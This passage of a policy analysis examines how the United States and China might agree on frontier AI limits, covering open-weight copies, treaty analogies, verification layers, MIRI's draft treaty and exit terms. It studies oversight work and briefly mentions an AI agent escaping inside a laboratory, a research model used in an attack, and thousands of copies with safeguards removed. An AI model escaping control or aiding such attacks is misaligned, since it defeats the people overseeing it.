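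A realistic first agreement would contain shared tests and a very short list of dangerous abilities, perhaps only serious help with biological and chemical weapons. Both governments fear that terrorists will get such weapons, and neither gains much commercially from models that help make them. Cyber abilities would be harder to list because defenders use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Journal du Net that customers who cannot get full access to closed models need an open one to defend themselves.

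### Copies already in circulation

An agreement would come too late to control model weights that people had already downloaded. If it took effect in January 2027, it would leave out Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open and Large 4. Each further year of negotiation would add more models to that list.

Governments have no list of who holds an open-weight model's files. A copy runs without contacting the developer, so nobody can switch it off remotely, and an order to delete it would depend on its owner's honesty. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 8,164 repackaged copies of models with their safeguards removed by March 2026. Such copies can stay online after a hosting site removes the original.

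Licences do not solve this. Large 4's licence allows retraining and commercial use but requires a separate agreement from anyone offering the model as a service, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral could enforce that term against a hosting company that operates openly, but it would struggle to enforce any term against an anonymous group.

Some users like open models partly because their release is permanent. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, told Journal du Net that open release guarantees nobody can ever cut off access, because doing so is much harder once the weights have been copied across the internet. This would reassure a criminal using the model as well as a hospital that depends on it.

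Two countries could still limit some of the harm from old copies of models. They could require large hosting companies to verify their customers' identities, make software companies fix flaws sooner, or have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Old copies will also become less useful for attacking computer systems as defenders fix the flaws those models can find. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer, which is another reason to put biological capabilities first on any list.

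### The INF Treaty and the problem of the third country

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty limited two powers but not a third. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them.

China was not a party to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and kept building the missiles it banned. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Its formal reason was that Russia had deployed a missile that broke the range limit, but Trump had also complained that China was free to build missiles that the United States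 could not.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union removed a whole class of missiles from Europe and lasted three decades, so an agreement between two rivals can be worth signing even if it leaves other countries out. But China, which wasn't a party, kept building missiles of the kind the treaty banned, and this added to the United States' reasons for leaving.

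The ban applied only to ground-launched missiles, so either side could put a missile of similar range on a ship. An AI agreement limited to published weights would have the same weakness, because it would not cover hosted services with the same capabilities.

The comparison fails mainly because of timing. China had to design and build each missile, and decades passed before its force became a major argument against the treaty. In AI, the third country is already close behind. According to Mistral figures reported by Stanciuc, Large 4 scored 79% on the flaw-finding test when its weights were released, level with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. On that one task, developers outside the two countries had no measurable lag behind the best Chinese open models, rather than the 12-month lag assumed in the earlier 24-month example. Their lag behind the best closed models is probably longer.

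Missiles also stay where their owners put them. Once the two sides had cut up a missile, nobody could use it, whereas deleting one copy of a model leaves every other copy usable. France is a US ally with a working regulator, which makes it much easier to bring into an agreement than China was then.

### The Montreal Protocol and pressure on outsiders

From the beginning, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 had provisions for countries that did not join. It limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only after it had been joined by at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from nonmembers, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of some products that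 contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Nonmembers that obeyed the limits could be exempted from these measures.

This took away much of the advantage of staying out, because a factory could not move to a non-member and sell its CFCs back to the members. The protocol also gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for their conversion. China joined in 1991, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

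A US–China agreement could use both methods. The two countries could jointly adopt a rule like the one MacCarthy proposed for American hosting companies, with the shared tests as the condition, and offer testing tools and expertise to countries that joined. Together they account for most of the world's capable models by almost any count, so they would easily meet a threshold like the two-thirds rule. The hosting rule would give Mistral a commercial reason to take the tests even if France never signed.

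Trade measures worked for CFCs because the chemicals were physical goods that passed through ports. Model weights cross borders as ordinary data, so a hosting rule would not stop a criminal group from downloading an untested model from a site in a third country.

The protocol also had difficulties that an agreement on AI would share. It required the parties to consider restricting goods that non-members had made with the chemicals but that did not contain them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the parties decided that this was not feasible, largely because nobody could reliably identify such goods. A distilled model is hard to identify for a similar reason, since it contains none of its teacher's weights. The protocol also let people keep the refrigerators they already owned. Letting people keep existing AI models would have a longer-lasting effect, because model weights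 do not wear out as refrigerators do.

DuPont and other producers could also sell replacements for CFCs, so they had less to lose from the limits. A developer whose business depends on open release has no equally good replacement if it withholds its weights. By the end of the 1980s, the scientific evidence about what CFCs did to the ozone layer was also firmer than today's evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

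### From two parties to many

If the two governments want others to join later, they should define the agreement's terms by models and activities rather than by country. A test for dangerous biological abilities can apply to a French model unchanged, but a promise about "American and Chinese laboratories" would have to be renegotiated. The INF Treaty was hard to extend partly because it listed the two sides' own missiles and bases. In 2007 Washington and Moscow called for a worldwide version of its missile ban, but no agreement followed.

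Other countries could adopt the same definitions without joining the agreement. GCSP reports that South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards body's framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all use or contemplate a threshold near 10^26 operations. California, New York and China have introduced duties to report serious incidents, and the GCSP article suggests a common deadline of about 72 hours. Legal definitions are converging faster than political positions. But the EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a European developer could have duties at home that its American and Chinese competitors would not.

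The EU would be the most useful third party. Its law already applies to Mistral, the leading developer outside the two countries. The law's lighter rules for openly licensed models do not cover those with systemic risk, but according to news.at, Mistral's documents do not give Large 4's classification. If the European Commission accepted the shared tests as evidence under EU law, Mistral would come within the same system without a new treaty. France and the EU might still refuse to adopt standards that the United States and China had written without them, which is a reason to consult them early.

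MacCarthy and Schonander propose widening the talks through networks of specialists from national regulators, who meet often and share methods without giving each other orders. One example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, set up in November 2024, whose members include the United States, Britain, France and the EU, but not China. Admitting a Chinese institute, or holding joint exercises with one, would be simpler than founding a new organisation. Such a network could spread good tests quickly but couldn't require anyone to use them.

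Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 that China planned to set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. Beijing presents it largely as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. That could attract governments outside the existing network that care more about access to AI than about frontier risks.

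The body that Beijing founded and hosts would be a poor forum for a US–China safety agreement. Washington is unlikely to submit its companies to that body's rules, particularly after Trump's remarks in Shenzhen against global regulation. China would have the same objection to a US-led coalition on AI rules, an idea that came up at a G7 meeting in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both projects separate from the bilateral talks.

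If the two governments had already agreed on a set of tests, the Chinese organisation could still be useful later by helping its members run them, while the network of safety institutes did the same for its own. Countries on both sides would then use the same tests without having to join the same organisation. For this to work, both governments would have to publish the tests, except for the parts that would teach someone how to build a weapon.

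## Checking compliance and leaving the agreement

If the two governments agreed on a set of tests, each would want to know whether the other's developers had run them. A government can confirm some promises from public information, but for others it would need inspectors inside the other country's laboratories.

### Four promises, from the easiest to check to the hardest

| Commitment | What someone must observe | Who could observe it | Secret at risk |
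| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning of serious incidents | That an incident happened, and when the warning came | The victim, security companies, the developer's staff | How a system failed and which weaknesses it found |
| Testing before release | That the developer tested the model it released and reported the true results | An outside auditor or a national testing institute | The model's weights, and dangerous test questions |
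| Limits on large training runs | Where large groups of chips are and what they are computing | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, chip suppliers | Training methods, data, and military uses of the chips |
| Limits on research | What researchers, and AI systems that do research, are working on | Colleagues, resident auditors, intelligence agencies | Nearly all of a laboratory's unpublished ideas |

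Incident warnings come first mainly because many incidents have a victim outside the company. Hugging Face could have reported the break-in of July 2026 regardless of what OpenAI did. But if an agent escapes inside a laboratory and staff catch it there, no outsider knows, so a foreign government would depend on the company or someone who worked there to report it.

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a building to house them, but research needs much less. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

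### Open-weight models and models that stay inside a laboratory

Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, so a developer that published false scores would risk exposure within days. Testing reveals no secrets, since the weights are already public. Outsiders can also count the model's parameters, but not the tokens it was trained on, so they can only estimate whether its training stayed below a limit on computation.

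Outsiders can query a closed model that a company sells, but the answers reveal little about how the company trained it. They reveal nothing about models the company keeps for its own use, such as the internal research model behind much of the Hugging Face attack. To check an internal model, a foreign government would need either access to the company or technology that can test the model without exposing it. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted such technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

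Checking is therefore easiest for the models that matter most for misuse by private groups and hardest for those that matter most for loss of control. An agreement that began with the easy checks would leave the risk of loss of control largely to each country's own laws.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how states might check rules on AI projects that use thousands of specialised chips for months. Each developer would first declare, in confidence, which large groups of chips it owns and what it does with them. Inspectors would then have four jobs:

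- confirm that the declared work really produced the model the developer presents
- confirm that the model, its data and its code meet the agreed rules
- confirm that the declared chips did no other large job
- confirm that the country has no large groups of chips it failed to declare

Suppose an agreement required every frontier model to pass a test of whether it helps users with biological weapons, and OpenAI declared a new training run. Inspectors would check that this run produced the model OpenAI submitted, and then test that model. They would also check that the run accounts for the declared chips' working time, and look for undeclared chips elsewhere in the United States. If all four checks succeeded, OpenAI could not have trained a second, untested model on a large scale.

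Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all four jobs. The table shows the state of each layer in July 2025.

| Layer | What it watches | What existed | What engineers or governments must still build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of the code, data and models it ran | Early versions from Nvidia, Huawei and others | Chips that resist attack by a capable state |
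| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Designs, but no complete system | Taps that both sides trust, and software to compare the data with the declared work |
| Physical sensors | Electricity use, heat and similar signs | Incomplete methods for rerunning parts of a training job | Suitable sensors, sealed server cases and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Long practice in other fields | Protected channels and regular contact with inspectors |
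| Interviews | What staff say when inspectors ask | Long practice in arms control | Agreed questions and rights of access |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Working agencies in both countries | Little new technology, though nobody knows how well it would work |

The chip features rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. That software logs each job, and the chip signs a certificate recording which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let an inspector test a developer's encrypted model. The inspector would learn whether the model passed without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the test questions.

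This would protect both secrets involved in testing before release, but only if the chips are secure. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

Network taps avoid this problem because they don't rely on the AI chip's own reports. Small devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a separate computer checks whether the sample fits the declared job. Both states would examine the design, take some of the devices apart and limit how much information could leave the building. The most revealing taps would require changes to hardware beside the AI chips, and the manufacturers keep that hardware's design secret.

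With physical sensors, inspectors would start by rerunning random pieces of the declared job on computers they trust and checking that the results roughly match. They would then estimate how much electricity the whole job should have used and compare this with the meters. If the declared work should have used 80 units and the meters show 100, the developer has to account for the other 20. The method is imprecise, so it suits a rule that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. High precision might require millions of sensors, one for every chip.

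The three layers that rely on people and intelligence work could start soonest. Big AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. How well this works depends on how many of them know about the violation and how loyal they are. It will probably work less well as AI systems take over more of the research.

Using several layers for the same job raises the chance of detection. If two independent layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they have a 75% chance. The four jobs don't back each other up in this way, because a violation missed in one may never be checked in the others. If inspectors are excellent at testing declared models but poor at finding undeclared chips, the whole system is about as good as their search for chips.

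Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but those answers still have to be developed into working equipment. They expect that a determined state could defeat the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress.

### A draft treaty from November 2025

MIRI, the Californian institute where Scher works, has published the most demanding proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think such AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. The treaty's limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run takes.

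| Training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The draft's upper limit on computation is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the draft's limit, and the largest Chinese runs took about 20 times the limit, so no company could lawfully train another frontier model. People could keep using existing ones. The draft would do little about misuse of open weights that have already been released, because removing a model's refusals takes far less than 10^22 operations.

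Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose this size to match the training limits. They assume that each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, using low-precision arithmetic, so a group of 16 would reach the upper limit in:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

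Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would watch the data centres with cameras and power measurements and rerun some of the declared jobs. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

A limit on computation alone wouldn't work for long. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, according to a study that Scher and colleagues cite. After three more years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model as capable as one that now takes 2.7 × 10^25. The draft therefore also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training across many scattered sites and on more powerful AI chips. Research on particular uses, such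 as medical diagnosis, could continue.

The United States and China would begin as the only members of the executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. The search for chips could also go in stages, covering data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty.

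Under the draft agreement, the United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo some benefits of better AI, and inspections might leak secrets. The paper acknowledges these drawbacks and accepts that the political will doesn't exist. The draft is still useful because it shows how much two governments would have to inspect to stop frontier development rather than just make it safer.

### Checking limits on research

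Scher later catalogued 28 possible measures for the part of that treaty that is hardest to check. Eight would help find or discourage secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of declared chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

To detect secret projects, he would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for the informant's family. The group of people to watch is fairly small, since perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI.

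He prefers automatic checks for declared laboratories. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only what looks like forbidden research, so foreign inspectors would see few trade secrets. Someone would still have to prove that the system had read everything and that nobody had fooled it. Auditors could also work inside the company full time, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

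Scher is cautious about how well these measures would work. Five of the 28 aren't really verification, and the ones that monitor chips need much more engineering. Tests for unexplained improvements in AI models can't help if inspectors don't know a model exists. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to get worse if AI systems learn to do research by themselves, because a hidden project would then need chips but few people. He also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression. That risk is serious because the scheme would have the state follow researchers' jobs, read their files and question them.

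### When cheating pays

A government that thinks about breaking its promise can compare what it would gain with what it risks. Cheating pays when:

G > p × C

Here G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance that the other side detects it, and C is what the cheater loses if caught, including whatever it gained by cheating.

Suppose that secretly exceeding a training limit is worth 20 to a country and that being caught would cost it 50. If the only check has a 30% chance of success, the expected cost is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so cheating pays. The check would have to succeed at least 40% of the time to remove the temptation. A second, independent check that is no better than the first would be enough:

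p = 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%, so the expected cost is 0.51 × 50 = 25.5

Two mediocre checks can therefore deter a country that a single one would not. But if the country lost only 15 by being caught, it would still gain from cheating even if detection were certain.

The penalty for breaking an agreement between the United States and China could be low. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that damage to a country's reputation would be the main reason to comply. Washington has fewer threats left to make because it already restricts the chips China can buy. It could ease those restrictions and warn that it would restore them if China broke the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification might replace some blanket bans if inspectors could confirm how buyers use exported chips. Easing the restrictions would give Beijing something to lose, but it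 would also tie safety to chip policy, which Sheehan thinks would harm the safety work.

The formula also depends on a government acting once it detects something, but the evidence may be unclear. For example, a high electricity reading might come from a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand a temporary shutdown. Checks are also useful when neither side wants to cheat, as in an assurance game, because they can give each government the confidence to hold back.

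### Distrust, secrecy and hidden sites

Sceptics doubt that any of this could work between the two governments. Even Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they admit that this could undermine the whole agreement. They think intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100, but their proposed treaty would require countries to find groups of 17.

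Secrecy is just as big an obstacle. OpenAI might have to let a system partly controlled by China examine its code and data to prove it had obeyed a training limit. US agencies already accuse Chinese companies of extracting American models' abilities. Both militaries would also object to foreign inspectors near their computers.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States, Russia and other former Soviet states allowed hundreds of inspections under the START I nuclear treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. But an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, whereas a leaked copy of a model's weights gives the other side the model itself. Companies therefore have good reason to wait for technology that can check a model without revealing it.

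The best reply to the sceptics is that modest commitments need little checking. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can skip some of the four jobs when confirming a narrow claim. They don't have to search China for hidden data centres to check that Moonshot ran the agreed tests on a particular model. The temptation to cheat is also smaller. If a country gained 2 units by skipping a test and lost 10 if caught, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to offset the gain. And if China did skip its tests, the United States would still benefit from its own.

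Some stronger commitments are also easy to check. If the two governments agreed on a list of abilities that would bar a model from being published, either could download any published model it suspected of having them and test it.

This reply doesn't answer the sceptics' objection to a long slowdown. If American companies took an extra year or two to reach a critical capability, as Amodei wants, a Chinese project that secretly continued could gain a great deal, and the US government would have to look for it. The sceptics' case against such an agreement is strong for now, and delay may strengthen it because chips are becoming more numerous and powerful, and training methods more efficient. Baker and colleagues themselves doubt that verification could hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and see it as a way to give defenders time to prepare.

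### How the limits would end

A limit that makes sense for today's models may be useless or needlessly strict in five years, so both governments would want to know how it ends. Finke examined a range of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none has a provision for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most only provide a way for a dissatisfied member to leave.

He recommends that a limit on training computation last five years. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions under which developers could safely use more computation. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse.

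The simpler options for ending the limit have weaknesses. A fixed date is unambiguous, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but a government may not want to be bound by the panel's opinion. Several years without a serious incident would be weak evidence that lifting the limit is safe, because they would show only that AI was safe with the limit in place.

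Finke's plan leaves the hardest negotiation until the end, when companies will be pressing to resume. But two governments that can't yet agree on what would make AI safe enough may find it easier to agree on a deadline for deciding.

### What a leaving country keeps

A country that left would keep its chips, data centres and researchers, along with anything it had learned from the other side's safety work. These could matter more than the formal terms of exit. Suppose it had 100,000 H100s in declared facilities and each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is a cautious assumption. It could complete a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft, in:

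10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Scher and colleagues want to prevent a country from building up its chip industry as a member and then leaving. Their draft would let the executive council cap yearly chip production and would require both the United States and China to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment. Keeping chips in known places would also make them easier for other countries to disable. This may reassure countries that stay in the agreement, but it won't attract a government that fears an attack on its data centres.

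Finke would allow a member to leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement suddenly starts to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave before the outsider finished building one. A longer notice period would give the country that stays more time to respond. Notice of any length protects that country only if the limits and inspections continue until the last day.

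Exit terms also affect whether a government signs. Signing is less risky if the government can leave when circumstances change, and Finke argues that a member with no acceptable way out is more likely to break the rules. The drawback is that the other government can leave too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, 30 years after signing it, under a clause that allowed withdrawal for extraordinary events. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other members still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid.

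Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke would leave out an exit clause only if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. An agreement between the United States and China alone wouldn't meet that condition, since Mistral is already close behind the best Chinese open models.

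A modest agreement could have much looser terms, because a country that stopped taking part in shared tests would keep the tests and could go on using them at no loss to the other. The incident channel should be separate from any exit clause, because both governments would need it most just after one of them left.
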